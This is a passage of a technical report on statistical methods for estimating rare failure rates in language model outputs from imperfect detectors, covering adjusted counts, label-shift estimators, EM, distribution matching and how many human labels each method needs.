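Suppose the developer labels 10,000 random deployment outputs and shifts the intercept until the predicted number of failures in that sample equals the observed number. At π = 0.0001, the expected number is one. The fitted prevalence is zero if the sample contains no failures, around 100 per million if it contains one, and around 200 per million if it contains two. The recalibrated average therefore adds little to a direct count of failures in the sample.

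The detector can still help by correcting for a sample whose scores happen to be higher or lower than those of the whole deployment. This removes at most a fraction R² of the estimate's variance. For the normal-curve detector that fraction is 9%, so using the scores reduces the variance about as much as adding 1,000 labels to the 10,000.

Card and Smith reach a similar view by simulation. When they could sample the target documents at random, using the proportion of positives in the labelled sample beat averaging the classifier's predicted probabilities at every sample size, even when the classifier had the right form. They suggest that a few hundred labels are often enough, but that is far too few when failures occur once in 10,000 cases.

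Sampling by score puts more labels where failures are likely. In one simulation, *Calibrate-Extrapolate* (2024) drew up to 200 items from each of ten score bands and fitted a logistic curve from score to probability (Platt scaling). The raw scores averaged 39.7%, the recalibrated scores averaged 20.4%, and the true rate was 20.0%. Because the selection depended only on the score, it did not distort the failure rate within a band. In another simulation, the recalibrated estimate was 24.1%, and its interval of 23.6% to 24.7% excluded the true rate of 23.1%. An error of one percentage point is tolerable in that simulation, but it would be a hundred times π in the standing example.

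*Calibrate Globally, Measure Everywhere* (Xu, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind that Pinterest runs on live traffic. The system divides a model's scores into buckets and estimates the prevalence in each from a regularly refreshed sample of platform traffic labelled by a language model. For each group of users in an experiment, it multiplies each bucket's prevalence by the share of the group's views in that bucket, then adds up the results. In about 300 audits, the 95% interval contained the estimate from direct labelling 92% of the time. As with OpenAI's graders, errors shared by both estimates would not show up in this comparison.

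One audit examined filters that removed high-scoring content in two categories with prevalences of roughly 1% to 4%. Direct labelling gave reductions of 0.70 and 0.31 percentage points, while the bucket method gave 1.03 and 0.49. Xu and colleagues consider the estimates similar in sign and magnitude, but the bucket method overstated both reductions by about half. The method assumes that the makeup of the content within each bucket stays the same, but a filter that acts on the score may change it.

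When failures are rare, most of the uncertainty comes from the lowest-scoring bucket. Xu and colleagues' variance formula weights each bucket's variance by the square of its share of traffic, and almost all traffic scores near zero. If 200 labelled outputs from that bucket contain no failures, its failure rate could still be as high as 1.5%. A fitted curve will give a much lower estimate, but that estimate comes from the curve's assumed shape rather than from the labels.

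## Estimators that use the full confusion matrix or score distribution

The adjusted count describes a detector only by its TPR and FPR at one threshold. Many detectors provide more information, either by sorting outputs into several categories or by giving scores whose whole distribution depends on π. Several estimators use this extra information, but they all still assume label shift and need to know how the detector treats ordinary outputs.

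### Black-box shift estimation

Lipton and colleagues estimate class frequencies using any detector that assigns each output to one of k classes. They call the method black-box shift estimation because it uses only the detector's predictions, which may be biased or uncalibrated. It has four steps:

1. Run the detector on labelled outputs that it was not trained on. For every pair of classes i and j, record the fraction of all labelled outputs that the detector assigns to i and that truly belong to j. These fractions form the joint confusion matrix C.
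2. Run the detector on the deployment outputs and record the fraction it assigns to each class. These fractions form a vector μ.
3. Solve the linear equations C·w = μ. Each weight w_j is the frequency of class j in deployment divided by its frequency in the labelled data.
4. Multiply each weight by the frequency of its class in the labelled data.

Take the standing detector and a labelled sample that is half failures. A randomly chosen labelled output is a flagged failure with probability 0.4, a flagged non-failure with probability 0.0005, a missed failure with probability 0.1 and an unflagged non-failure with probability 0.4995. The equations are

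0.4·w₁ + 0.0005·w₀ = 0.0010799
0.1·w₁ + 0.4995·w₀ = 0.9989201.

The solution is w₁ = 0.0002 and w₀ = 1.9998. Multiplying w₁ by 0.5 gives a prevalence of 0.0001, which is correct.

With two classes, this estimate always equals the adjusted count. If q₁ and q₀ are the two results of step 4, the first equation is TPR·q₁ + FPR·q₀ = flag rate, and adding the two equations gives q₁ + q₀ = 1. Substituting 1 − q₁ for q₀ gives q₁ = (flag rate − FPR)/J. The class frequencies in the labelled data cancel out, so the amount of enrichment doesn't affect the formula.

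Lipton and colleagues mainly wanted the weights for retraining a classifier. They note that weights can be negative for classes that are rare in deployment, and they set these to zero because a negative weight would reward errors.

### The error bound and the rarest class

Lipton and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the squared error of the weights is at most

(K/σ²) · (‖w‖²·log n / n + k·log N / N),

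where n is the number of labelled outputs, N the number of deployment outputs, K a constant and ‖w‖² the sum of the squared weights. The bound holds once n exceeds 80·log n/σ².

Solving the equations can multiply errors by as much as 1/σ, where σ is the smallest singular value of C and measures how close C is to having no inverse. If the detector cannot tell two classes apart, σ is zero. With a perfect detector, σ equals the frequency of the rarest class in the labelled data. This is the largest value σ can take, because the entries in that class's column of C add up to that frequency.

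This is why enriched data help. For the standing detector, σ is 0.38 when half the labelled outputs are failures and 0.00008 when one in 10,000 is a failure. The bound applies only with at least about 4,600 labels in the first case and about 330 billion in the second.

But the bound limits the absolute error, and it does not shrink as failures get rarer. With 10,000 labels of each class and a million deployment outputs, the constants in the proof give a bound of about 40 percentage points on the error in the prevalence estimate. The delta method gives a much more realistic standard error of 0.04 percentage points, nearly all of it from uncertainty in the FPR, as with the adjusted count. Enrichment makes the equations easy to solve, but it does not make the FPR estimate more precise.

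When the total number of labels is fixed, splitting them equally between failures and non-failures can make the estimate less precise. Lipton and colleagues recommend equal class sizes for a developer who makes no assumption about deployment. With 10,000 labels split equally, uncertainty about the FPR contributes a standard error of 560 per million, compared with 398 per million for 100 failures and 9,900 non-failures. A developer who already expects failures to be rare is therefore better off labeling mostly non-failures.

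### Confusion between common classes

The full confusion matrix is useful when there are several kinds of non-failure. Suppose a detector sorts outputs into failures, sensitive outputs (acceptable answers about violence, for instance) and ordinary outputs. The table shows how it classifies outputs from each true class.

| Detector's verdict | Failures | Sensitive outputs | Ordinary outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
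| Failure | 80% | 1% | 0.01% |
| Sensitive | 15% | 89% | 5% |
| Ordinary | 5% | 10% | 94.99% |

A million deployment outputs contain 100 failures, 100,000 sensitive outputs and 899,900 ordinary ones. The detector labels 80 of the failures, 1,000 of the sensitive outputs and 90 of the ordinary ones as failures, for a total of 1,170.

If sensitive outputs double to 200,000, false flags nearly double too. A two-class adjusted count that uses the old FPR would rise from 100 failures per million to about 1,340, although the number of failures has not changed. The three-class method would still average 100, because it also estimates how common sensitive outputs are.

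The drawback is that errors in the rates for the common classes now affect the estimate for the rare one. Suppose that, in the original mix, the detector calls 5% of ordinary outputs sensitive, but the validation sample puts this rate at 6%. The other error rates are correct, except that the rate at which ordinary outputs are called ordinary is one percentage point too low to match. The method then attributes too many "sensitive" verdicts to ordinary outputs and estimates the sensitive share as 8.9% instead of 10%. This lowers the expected number of false flags by about 108, and the method attributes those flags to failures instead. The estimated failure rate rises to 234 per million. An equal error in the other direction, 4% instead of 5%, gives −31 per million.

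With 1,000 labelled ordinary outputs, the standard error of that 5% is 0.7 percentage points, so mistakes of this size would be common. The developer has to measure the confusion between the two common classes precisely, even if nobody cares about that distinction.

Lipton and colleagues suggest merging classes when the confusion matrix has no inverse, or using predicted probabilities instead of verdicts. Merging sensitive and ordinary outputs would remove the leak in this example, but changes in the mix would again affect the estimate. Merging failures with another class would leave the developer without a separate estimate of the failure rate.

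### Shrinking towards no shift

Azizzadenesheli, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Regularized Learning for Domain Adaptation under Label Shifts*, modify the method for small samples. They write each weight as 1 + θ_j, so that θ is zero if the class frequencies have not changed, and choose the θ that minimises

‖C·θ − b‖ + Δ·‖θ‖.

Here b is each verdict's frequency in deployment minus its frequency in the labelled data, and Δ reflects the uncertainty about C. The final weights are 1 + λθ_j, where λ ranges from 0, which ignores the estimated shift, to 1, which applies it in full.

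This kind of caution makes sense if deployment probably resembles the labelled data. With enriched data, the developer knows that it doesn't. In terms of prevalence, the final estimate is

(1 − λ)·ρ + λ·(estimate without shrinkage),

where ρ is the prevalence in the labelled data. If ρ is 0.5 and λ is 0.99, a correct estimate of 100 failures per million becomes 5,099. Keeping this bias below 10 per million would require a λ above 0.99998.

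The penalty Δ does not change the estimate here. Because neither norm is squared, the minimum stays exactly at the solution of C·θ = b as long as Δ is below σ. For the standing detector on balanced data, σ is 0.38, well above the typical error in C of about 0.02 with 2,000 labels. The rule that Azizzadenesheli and colleagues give for choosing λ also applies the full correction after about four deployment outputs in this example. The regularised method then gives the same estimate as the adjusted count, including the noise from the FPR.

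Their experiments tested the weights mainly by how well they worked for retraining a classifier. In one experiment on images of handwritten digits, ignoring the shift gave the best accuracy with very few target images, an intermediate λ was best with 10 to 500, and the full correction was best with more than 1,000. A small error in the weights may hardly affect a classifier's accuracy but can make a count of rare failures useless.

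### Maximum likelihood by repeated correction

The prior correction converts scores from one prevalence to another, but the developer has to supply the new prevalence. In 2002, Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, proposed estimating it by repeating the correction. Their method is a case of expectation-maximisation (EM), a general technique for maximising a likelihood when some data, here the true labels, are missing:

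1. Start with the prevalence in the training data, or with a guess.
2. Correct every deployment score to the current prevalence.
3. Average the corrected scores and make the result the new prevalence.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the prevalence stops changing.

The next table applies this to five outputs with scores from a detector trained on balanced data.

| | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 | Output 4 | Output 5 | Average |
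|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First iteration, prevalence 0.5 | 0.900 | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.400 |
| Second iteration, prevalence 0.4 | 0.857 | 0.500 | 0.222 | 0.069 | 0.069 | 0.343 |

The first iteration does not change the scores, because the current prevalence equals the training prevalence. In the second, the prior odds fall by a third, to 0.4/0.6, and so do the odds for every output. The first output's odds, for example, go from 9 to 6, which is a probability of 6/7. Further iterations bring the average down to about 0.266.

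That final value maximises the likelihood of the deployment scores. Write L for an output's likelihood ratio, which is the odds given by its score divided by the prior odds in the training data. Apart from a constant, the log-likelihood of π is the sum over all outputs of

log(1 + π·(L − 1)).

Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2019) showed in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* that EM cannot stop at a local maximum that isn't global, a possibility Saerens and colleagues had warned about. Each term of the log-likelihood is the logarithm of a linear function of π, so the log-likelihood is concave and every local maximum is global.

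EM can still be very slow when failures are rare. In the tests by Saerens and colleagues, with 10% to 90% positives, five iterations were always enough. With the normal-curve detector, whose score distributions are three standard deviations apart, EM starting from a prevalence of 50% would still estimate several thousand failures per million after five iterations when the true rate is 100 per million. Close to the answer, each iteration removes only about 9% of the remaining error. A program that stops when the estimate changes by less than 0.0001 between iterations would report several hundred failures per million.

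*Fisher consistency for prior probability shift* (2017) recommends solving the likelihood equation directly when there are two classes. A standard root-finding routine can quickly find the π at which the terms (L − 1)/(1 + π·(L − 1)) add up to zero.

### A maximum at zero

The maximum likelihood estimate of π is zero when the average of L over the deployment outputs is 1 or less, because the likelihood then falls as π rises from zero. L has an expected value of 1 for non-failures, so a deployment without failures often gives an estimate of exactly zero.

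For a detector that outputs only flags, the average of L is 1 or less exactly when the flag rate is no higher than the FPR, so maximum likelihood gives the adjusted count clipped at zero. This estimate has the same upward bias when averaged over many estimates. EM never reaches zero. Near zero, each iteration multiplies the estimate by roughly the average of L, so if that average is 0.99, the estimate falls by only about 1% per iteration.

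Scores of exactly 0 or 1 cause a different problem. An output with a score of 1 counts as a certain failure at every prevalence above zero. If rounding gives 50 ordinary outputs per million a score of 1, the EM estimate cannot fall below 50 failures per million. For scores of 0, *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* notes that no prior correction can recover a label the model has given zero probability.

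### How good the calibration has to be

EM treats the scores as correct probabilities for the training prevalence. When failures are rare, even a tiny error in the scores matters. On balanced data, calibrated scores for the standing detector would be 0.99875 for flagged outputs and 0.1668 for the rest. The next table shows the maximum-likelihood estimate for different scores of flagged outputs, with the other score held fixed and 100 failures per million outputs.

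| Score for flagged outputs | Estimated failures per million |
|---|---|
| 0.998 | 0 |
| 0.99875 | 100 |
| 0.999 | 349 |

Distinguishing 0.998 from 0.999 requires finding out whether one or two in a thousand flagged outputs in a balanced sample are non-failures, which again amounts to measuring the FPR. Black-box estimation needs the same information about non-failures, even though it does not need calibrated scores.

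At higher prevalences, which method works better depends largely on calibration. Alexandari and colleagues compared the methods on image datasets after changing the class frequencies. In a test with ten classes, 8,000 images and a large shift, the median squared error of the weights was 0.00795 for EM on raw scores and 0.00092 for black-box estimation with probabilities. Temperature scaling, a popular method that divides all log-odds by one number, lowered EM's error only to 0.00693. Adding a constant for each class, which they call bias correction, lowered it to 0.00022. With two classes, temperature scaling with bias correction is the same as Platt scaling. Even the lowest of these errors corresponds to a typical error of about 0.15 percentage points in a class's share, which is 15 times π in the standing example.

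Alexandari and colleagues also changed the starting prevalence from the fraction of positive labels in the validation sample to the average calibrated score in that sample. When nothing has shifted, EM then settles on that same average, so it correctly estimates no change even if the scores are slightly too high. This helps when prevalence is near the enriched level, but the deployment prevalence is far below it.

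Saerens and colleagues found that estimates were biased towards the training prevalence. They trained on balanced artificial data and tested on samples of 1,000. When 10% of the test cases were positive, the average estimate was 14.7% with EM and 18.1% with a confusion-matrix method. The comparison probably put the confusion-matrix method at a disadvantage, because they computed the matrix on the training data, where a classifier looks more accurate than it is.

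### Why maximum likelihood can be more precise

*A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (Garg, Wu and colleagues, 2020) explains how the two approaches are related. It proves that maximum likelihood converges on the true class frequencies if the scores are calibrated on the labelled data and the confusion matrix built from the predicted probabilities is invertible. Black-box estimation also requires an invertible confusion matrix.

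Garg and colleagues then show that a confusion matrix is a crude calibration method. It groups outputs by verdict and estimates the probability of each class as the fraction of the group's labelled outputs that belong to it. These probabilities are calibrated, but they ignore differences between outputs in the same group. When Garg and colleagues applied maximum likelihood to them, it performed about as well as black-box estimation, so the advantage of maximum likelihood comes from using finer scores rather than from the likelihood itself.

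One of their tests had a class with a frequency of 1%, and maximum likelihood had the smallest error there too. But the test used artificial data with known correct probabilities, so it left out the difficulty of calibrating scores in the tail.

Garg and colleagues also split the error of maximum likelihood into two parts. One comes from the finite deployment sample and shrinks as more outputs arrive. The other comes from miscalibration and does not. They work out an example with two equally accurate verdicts, in which the detector is right with probability p but its scores claim a probability c. Restated as an error in prevalence, their result is

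|(1 − 2π)·(p − c) / (1 − 2c)|.

The error is zero when π is one half and largest when one class is nearly empty. If c is 0.98 and the true accuracy differs from it by 0.001, the estimate for the rare class is off by about 0.001, which is ten times the value of π used in this report.

### Matching the distribution of scores

A third approach compares whole score distributions. Under label shift, the distribution of deployment scores is a mixture of the distributions for failures and non-failures, in proportions π and 1 − π. The developer estimates both distributions from labelled data, then chooses the π whose mixture best matches the deployment scores.

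Forman proposed the first such quantifier, the mixture model, in 2005. It compares cumulative distributions, which give the share of scores below each value. A later method, HDy, uses histograms and measures their difference by the Hellinger distance, which apart from a constant is

√(1 − Σ √(P_i·Q_i)),

where P_i and Q_i are the shares of the mixture and the deployment in bin i. HDy repeats the fit with 10, 20 and so on up to 110 bins and reports the median estimate. Maletzke, dos Reis and colleagues (2019), in *DyS*, generalise this to any measure of distance between the distributions.

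*A Comparative Evaluation of Quantification Methods* points out that each bin gives one linear equation for π. With two bins, an exact match gives the adjusted count. With more bins, the equations usually disagree because of sampling noise, and the choice of distance determines how much weight each one gets. Maximum likelihood belongs to the same family, because in large samples it amounts to minimising another measure of difference, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, without bins.

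*Kernel Density Estimation for Multiclass Quantification* (2024) replaces histograms with kernel density estimates, which place a small smooth bump at each labelled score and add the bumps together. This is mainly useful with three or more classes. *Distribution Matching for Graph Quantification Under Structural Covariate Shift* explains that separate histograms for each class cannot show how the predicted probabilities of different classes vary together. Smoothing can be risky when failures are rare, because moving just 0.01% of the non-failures into the range where failures score raises the expected number of false positives by 100 per million.

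### A rare class in a noisy histogram

Matching can miss rare failures because chance variation in the number of non-failures is larger than the total the failures add. If the normal-curve detector's scores are converted to probabilities calibrated on balanced data and divided into ten equal-width bins, the top bin covers scores from 0.9 to 1. In a million outputs, that bin contains about 12,800 non-failures, give or take 112, and 78 of the 100 failures. A mixture without any failures would fit the bin almost as well as the correct mixture.

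Narrower bins separate the extreme scores from the high ones. With 110 bins, the top bin contains about 1,090 non-failures, give or take 33, and 47 failures. If the two labelled distributions are known exactly, the best possible fit has a standard error of about 146 per million with 10 bins and 70 per million with 110. Maximum likelihood on the unbinned scores reduces it to 34 per million.

The choice of distance also affects the standard error. The squared Euclidean distance weights every bin equally, so random variation in the bin that holds 78% of the non-failures counts as much as a real excess in the top bin. With ten bins, the resulting estimate has a standard error of about 290 per million, twice that of the best fit.

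These results seem to contradict those of Maletzke and colleagues, who found that fewer bins were usually better. With the Hellinger distance, 95% of the best results came from using 14 bins or fewer. But their test samples contained only 10 to 500 items, and they varied the share of positives in steps of one percentage point. At a prevalence of 0.01%, a sample of 500 would usually contain no positives. Using few bins suits small samples with many positives, where narrow bins are mostly empty.

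Empty bins in the labelled data are also a problem. If no labelled non-failures fall in a narrow top bin, the fitted distribution implies that non-failures never score that high, so the method treats any deployment output in that bin as a failure. More generally, estimating the distribution of non-failures from 10,000 labels, rather than knowing it exactly, adds a standard error of about 680 per million with 110 bins and about 1,460 per million with 10.

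Better separation of the scores helps much more than a better distance. If the two normal curves were four standard deviations apart instead of three, the best single threshold would have a standard error of about 15 per million instead of 42, assuming known error rates. Estimating the FPR from 10,000 labelled non-failures would contribute a standard error of about 87 per million instead of 335. But the true FPR at that threshold is 13 per million, so the labelled sample would usually contain no false flags, and this would still be true if the FPR were a few times higher. An FPR of 50 per million would add almost 90 failures per million to the estimate.

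## How many labels the false-positive rate requires

When failures are rare, nearly all the error in an adjusted count comes from the FPR, so its precision depends mainly on how many non-failures the developer has labelled. Suppose the developer wants a standard error equal to a fraction c of π. Setting the FPR term of the variance equal to (c·π)² and solving for n₀, the number of labelled non-failures, gives

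n₀ = (1 − π)²·FPR(1 − FPR) / (J²·c²·π²).

In the running example (TPR 0.80, FPR 0.001, 100 failures per million outputs), about 2.5 million labelled non-failures are needed to keep the standard error from the FPR term to 25% of the true rate. Meeting the same target for the TPR term requires only four labelled failures, although a few dozen would be safer.

The developer could instead ignore the detector, label a random sample of m deployment outputs, and report the fraction that are failures. The standard error of that fraction is √(π(1 − π)/m), so

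m = (1 − π) / (c²·π).

Estimating the failure rate without the detector takes about 160,000 labels for the same precision, and the sample would contain about 16 failures. Correcting the detector's count takes almost 16 times as many labels.

| True failures per million | Labelled non-failures for the adjusted count | Random outputs to label directly |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 245 | 1,600 |
| 1,000 | 25,000 | 16,000 |
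| 100 | 2.5 million | 160,000 |
| 10 | 250 million | 1.6 million |

When prevalence falls tenfold, direct labelling needs ten times as many labels and the correction needs a hundred times as many. For this reason, Dobi and colleagues at Pinterest base the size of their validation samples on the number of negatives.

### The break-even with direct labelling

With equal numbers of labels, the two methods have the same standard error when FPR(1 − FPR)(1 − π) = J²·π. For rare failures, this means that the correction is more precise only if the FPR is below roughly

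J²·π.

In the running example, the limit is 64 per million, and the detector's FPR is 1,000 per million. A detector with these error rates would save labels only at a prevalence above about one in 640.

This comparison assumes that the developer already has enough labelled failures to measure the TPR. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* considers a case where the labels are a random sample of the outputs being evaluated, so the same sample has to supply both error rates. When failures are rare and the sample is large, its condition for the correction to win reduces to

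FPR < TPR·(2·TPR − 1)·π,

or 48 per million in the standing example. A detector that catches half of the failures or fewer can never meet it.

If a judge is equally accurate on both classes, the correction never beats human labels alone when the judge's accuracy is below about 85%. At 90% accuracy it does so for prevalences between 17% and 83%, and at 99.9% it does so for prevalences down to about 0.1%. The paper also tested seven language-model judges on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two anonymous responses. None was accurate enough for the correction to beat human labels alone, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, even the small GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough. Neither benchmark involves rare outcomes, which would make the accuracy requirement much harder to meet.

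Direct labelling also produces false positives, because reviewers make mistakes. If they wrongly call one output in 10,000 a failure, a sample of 160,000 will contain about 16 false failures alongside the 16 real ones. Dobi and colleagues found that taking the majority of three human reviews, rather than a single review, lowered the FPR by 1.9 percentage points in one policy area and 1.3 in another, so a single reviewer's FPR on those test sets was at least that high. A second review of every output marked as a failure would remove many of these errors with little extra work, since few outputs need it.

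### A lower FPR, or one measurement used many times

A much lower FPR would make the correction worthwhile, but a stricter threshold may not be enough, because it also lowers J and therefore the limit, J²·π, that the FPR must stay below. At a threshold of 4.1, the detector with normal-curve scores has an FPR of 21 per million, but the limit is about 2 per million. This detector's FPR is at least about five times the limit at every threshold. If the curves were four standard deviations apart instead of three, the detector could have an FPR of 13 per million with a limit of about 17 per million, so the correction would just beat direct labelling.

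The developer can also measure the FPR once and reuse it. *Semi-Automated Estimation of Weighted Rates for E-commerce Catalog Quality Monitoring*, by Sadinle, Bouyarmane and colleagues, describes such a system at Amazon. At the start of each measurement cycle, human auditors check a sample of product listings to measure the TPR and FPR of a classifier for defective listings. For the rest of the cycle, the system adjusts its count using those two rates, without new audits. Sadinle and colleagues state that this assumes the TPR and FPR are the same at the later time as at the start.

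In the standing example, the 2.5 million labels used to estimate the FPR would be enough for about 16 direct estimates of 160,000 labels each. A developer who publishes a figure every week for a year would save more than two-thirds of the labels by reusing the FPR estimate. But reuse is a poor way to measure the long-run failure rate, because the weekly figures share the error in the FPR and averaging does not reduce it. The mean for the year would still have a standard error of about 25%, compared with about 6% for the mean of 16 independent direct estimates.

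The FPR also has to be very stable. If it drifts from 0.00100 to 0.00102, the estimate moves by 25 failures per million, which is as large as the standard error with 2.5 million labels.

### When none of the labelled non-failures is flagged

The sample-size formula relies on a normal approximation, which fails when the expected number of false flags is small. In the standing example, if the FPR is 10 per million, the formula gives a sample size of only 25,000 labelled non-failures. A sample of that size would contain no false flags 78% of the time, and the developer would then estimate both the FPR and its standard error as zero.

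An exact binomial bound avoids this. It asks how high the FPR could be and still leave a 5% chance of seeing no false flags. Solving (1 − f)^n₀ = 0.05 gives

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n₀) ≈ 3/n₀.

Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. If the detector flags none of 10,000 labelled non-failures, the developer can be 95% confident that the FPR is below 300 per million. False positives could still account for 375 estimated failures per million, almost four times the true rate.

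For k false flags, the upper bound on the FPR is the rate at which k or fewer would occur 5% of the time. It is about 4.7/n₀ for one false flag, 6.3/n₀ for two and 7.8/n₀ for three.

The rule of three also limits how much an ideal detector could reduce labelling. Suppose a detector never flags a non-failure, but the developer has to use labels to show this. Directly labelling 160,000 outputs gives a 95% margin of about 49 failures per million. To be sure that false positives add no more than this margin to the corrected estimate, the developer would need about 76,000 labelled non-failures without a single flag, which is still about half as many labels as direct labelling uses.

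Sometimes the developer only needs to show that failures are rarer than some limit. *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* describes a method by Cameron and Baldock for solving this problem in animal herds with an imperfect test. The method gives the number of animals to test and a cut-off for the number of positives. If the positives don't exceed the cut-off, the investigator can conclude that the prevalence is below the limit.

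With the standing detector and a limit of one failure in 1,000 outputs, a system would pass if the detector flagged ten or fewer of 10,000 outputs. If the system's failure rate were exactly at the limit, the detector would flag about 18 outputs on average, and ten or fewer only 3% of the time. This test needs no new labels, but it depends on the FPR being right. If the true FPR were 0.0005 instead of 0.001, a system at the limit would wrongly pass 25% of the time.

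### Hard and easy non-failures

These calculations assume that the labelled non-failures are a random sample of those in deployment, which is usually untrue of enriched data. Many are outputs that a reviewer, a user or an older detector found suspicious but that turned out to be acceptable. Others are responses to collections of harmless prompts and are obviously not failures.

Suppose 1% of the non-failures in deployment are near misses, such as a news report quoting a threat, and the detector flags 8% of them but only 0.02% of the rest. The overall FPR is then about 0.1%, as in the standing example. If near misses make up half of the labelled non-failures, the measured FPR will be too high, at about 4%, and the adjusted count will give a failure rate of about −5%. If the labelled set contains no near misses, the measured FPR will be too low, at 0.02%, and the estimate will be about 1,100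 failures per million, 11 times the true rate.

More labels of the same kind would only make the wrong FPR look more certain. Larremore, Fosdick and colleagues call this "false precision" when it comes from surveying convenient groups such as blood donors (*Estimating SARS-CoV-2 seroprevalence and epidemiological parameters with uncertainty from serological surveys*, 2021).

Dobi and colleagues avoid the problem by drawing part of their validation sample with the same known probabilities as the content they measure, and weighting the results accordingly. A developer who can recognise near misses without labelling them, perhaps by topic, can also oversample them. In the example above, the most efficient plan gives near misses 16% of the labels and weights them back to 1%. This cuts the required number of labelled non-failures from 2.5 million to about 700,000, which is still more than four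 times as many as direct labelling needs.

### Dividing labels between failures and non-failures

For a fixed total number of labels, the variance is smallest when

n₀/n₁ = (1 − π)·√(FPR(1 − FPR)) / (π·√(TPR(1 − TPR))),

where n₁ is the number of labelled failures. At a prevalence of 20%, the standing detector needs about three labelled failures for every non-failure. At 0.01%, it needs 790 non-failures for every failure, so a budget of 10,000 labels would include only about 13 failures. Labelling 200 failures instead would raise the standard error by only about 1% and give a much more reliable TPR, which makes it the better choice.

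The formula contains the unknown π. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* proposes a procedure that uses the flag rate r in its place:

1. Label a small pilot sample, for example ten outputs of each class.
2. Estimate the TPR and FPR from the pilot, adding one correct and one incorrect verdict to each class so that neither error rate is exactly zero.
3. Divide the remaining labels so that n₀/n₁ is about (1/r − 1)·√(FPR/(1 − TPR)).

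The paper simulated the procedure with 200 labels, 1,000 unlabelled outputs, and a judge with a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.3. The procedure gave shorter confidence intervals than an equal split. However, with that judge and 100 labels of each class, the standard error when prevalence is near zero would be almost eight percentage points, several hundred times the prevalence π in the standing example.

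In the standing example, the procedure makes two large errors that happen to offset each other. The flag rate is almost 11 times the prevalence, which would lower the ratio from 790 to about 65 if the error rates were known. But ten labelled non-failures will almost certainly contain no false flags, so step 2 sets the FPR to 1/12, far above its true value of 0.001. If eight of the ten failures are flagged, this raises the ratio to about 530. That result is reasonable, but a developer who already knows that failures are rare doesn't need the pilot.

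In medical surveys, the tests themselves are costly. Investigators can use each one on a member of the public (the field sample) or on someone whose status they already know (the validation sample). Larremore and Fosdick studied how to divide the tests in a 2020 preprint, modelling prevalence and both error rates together. If all tests cost the same and the prevalence is close to zero, then by the variance formula, the best split is nearly equal between the field sample and the known negatives, because almost all positives in the field are false and both samples therefore measure nearly the same rate.

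Ignoring the validation sample makes a survey look much easier. Larremore and colleagues found in 2021 that about 1,000 field samples were enough to estimate a prevalence of 10% or less to within two percentage points, but they treated the test's sensitivity (90%) and specificity (above 99.9%) as known. In the standing example, a margin of two points would be 200 times π.

*Decision-theoretic recruitment and validation planning for depression surveys* (Liu, 2026) shows that uncertainty about the error rates can limit an estimate's precision, however large the survey. The planned survey, in China, would use a questionnaire whose sensitivity and specificity were both 0.86. An existing validation study had measured those rates on only 28 people with depression and 1,017 without. As a result, even an infinitely large survey would have a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points, more than the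 target of 2.0.

Liu then chose the sizes of all three samples together, making each proportional to the square root of its contribution to the variance divided by its cost. The resulting plan had 21,708 survey invitations, 240 validation participants with depression and 4,538 without. In simulations, it reached the target margin 53% of the time, compared with 0.03% for a plan that spent nearly the same budget but kept the old validation sample.

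Running the detector on another million language model outputs costs little compared with human labels, so a developer monitoring the model should spend almost the whole budget on validation.

### Adding the detector to a random labelled sample

If the developer labels a random sample of deployment outputs anyway, the detector can still help. Prediction-powered inference starts with the flag rate in the large unlabelled set and subtracts the detector's average error in the labelled sample:

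estimate = flag rate − average of (D − Y) over the labelled sample.

Here D is 1 for a flagged output and Y is 1 for a failure. The method needs neither the TPR nor the FPR. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* proves that, in large samples, the method has lower variance than the adjusted count unless the judge is perfect.

In the standing example, however, prediction-powered inference would need about 1.6 million labels for a standard error of 25%. That is fewer than the adjusted count needs but ten times as many as direct labelling needs. The number of false positives in the labelled sample varies far more than the number of failures, so subtracting the false positives adds noise.

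A tuned version, called PPI++, multiplies the detector's contribution by a factor λ. Setting λ to 1 gives the method just described, and setting it to 0 ignores the detector. The best value here is about 0.07, which reduces the required labels by 6%, from 160,000 with direct labelling to about 150,000.

The paper also derives an estimator from the efficient influence function, which is used to find the lowest variance any well-behaved estimator can reach. For yes-or-no verdicts, this estimator takes the failure rates among flagged and unflagged outputs in the labelled sample and weights each by that group's share of all outputs. It has the same large-sample variance as the tuned version, so no estimator can be much more precise using this detector and a random labelled sample.

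The gains are larger when neither class is rare. On data about human preferences between pairs of chatbots, with a random tenth labelled, the paper's 90% intervals were 0.27 to 0.30 wide for the efficient methods and 0.76 to 0.96 wide for the adjusted count. The simulations covered prevalences from 10% to 90%.

These methods need labels sampled at random from deployment, and they are badly biased on enriched data. If half of the labelled outputs are failures, the standing detector's average error in that sample is −0.0995, and prediction-powered inference estimates a prevalence of 10%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* found similar bias in simulations that changed the share of correct answers in the labelled set, while the adjusted count remained unbiased. The adjusted count is less precise, but it is the only one of these estimators that can use labels enriched by class.

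### Labelling the flagged outputs

In a random sample, nearly all the labels go to outputs that the detector did not flag. The developer could instead label all 1,080 flagged outputs in the standing example and find the 80 failures among them. This removes every false positive from the count, so the FPR no longer matters. The developer still doesn't know how many failures are among the 998,920 unflagged outputs, which in this example is 20.

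Most of the labels now go towards estimating how many failures the detector missed, here 20. If the developer labels u unflagged outputs at random, the standard error of that estimate is about √(998,920 × 20/u). A standard error of 25 requires about 32,000 labels. Labelling the flagged outputs as well brings the total to about 33,000, roughly a fifth of what direct labelling needs.

The 32,000 unflagged outputs would contain 0.64 failures on average. More than half the time they would contain none, and the estimate would then be 80 failures. By the rule of three, there could still be up to 94 missed failures, so the developer could say only that the total is between 80 and about 174. With 1,000 unflagged labels instead, the upper limit on the total would be about 3,080. Labelling the flags gives a firm lower limit with relatively few labels, but a useful upper limit requires labelling tens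 of thousands of unflagged outputs, almost all of which are fine.

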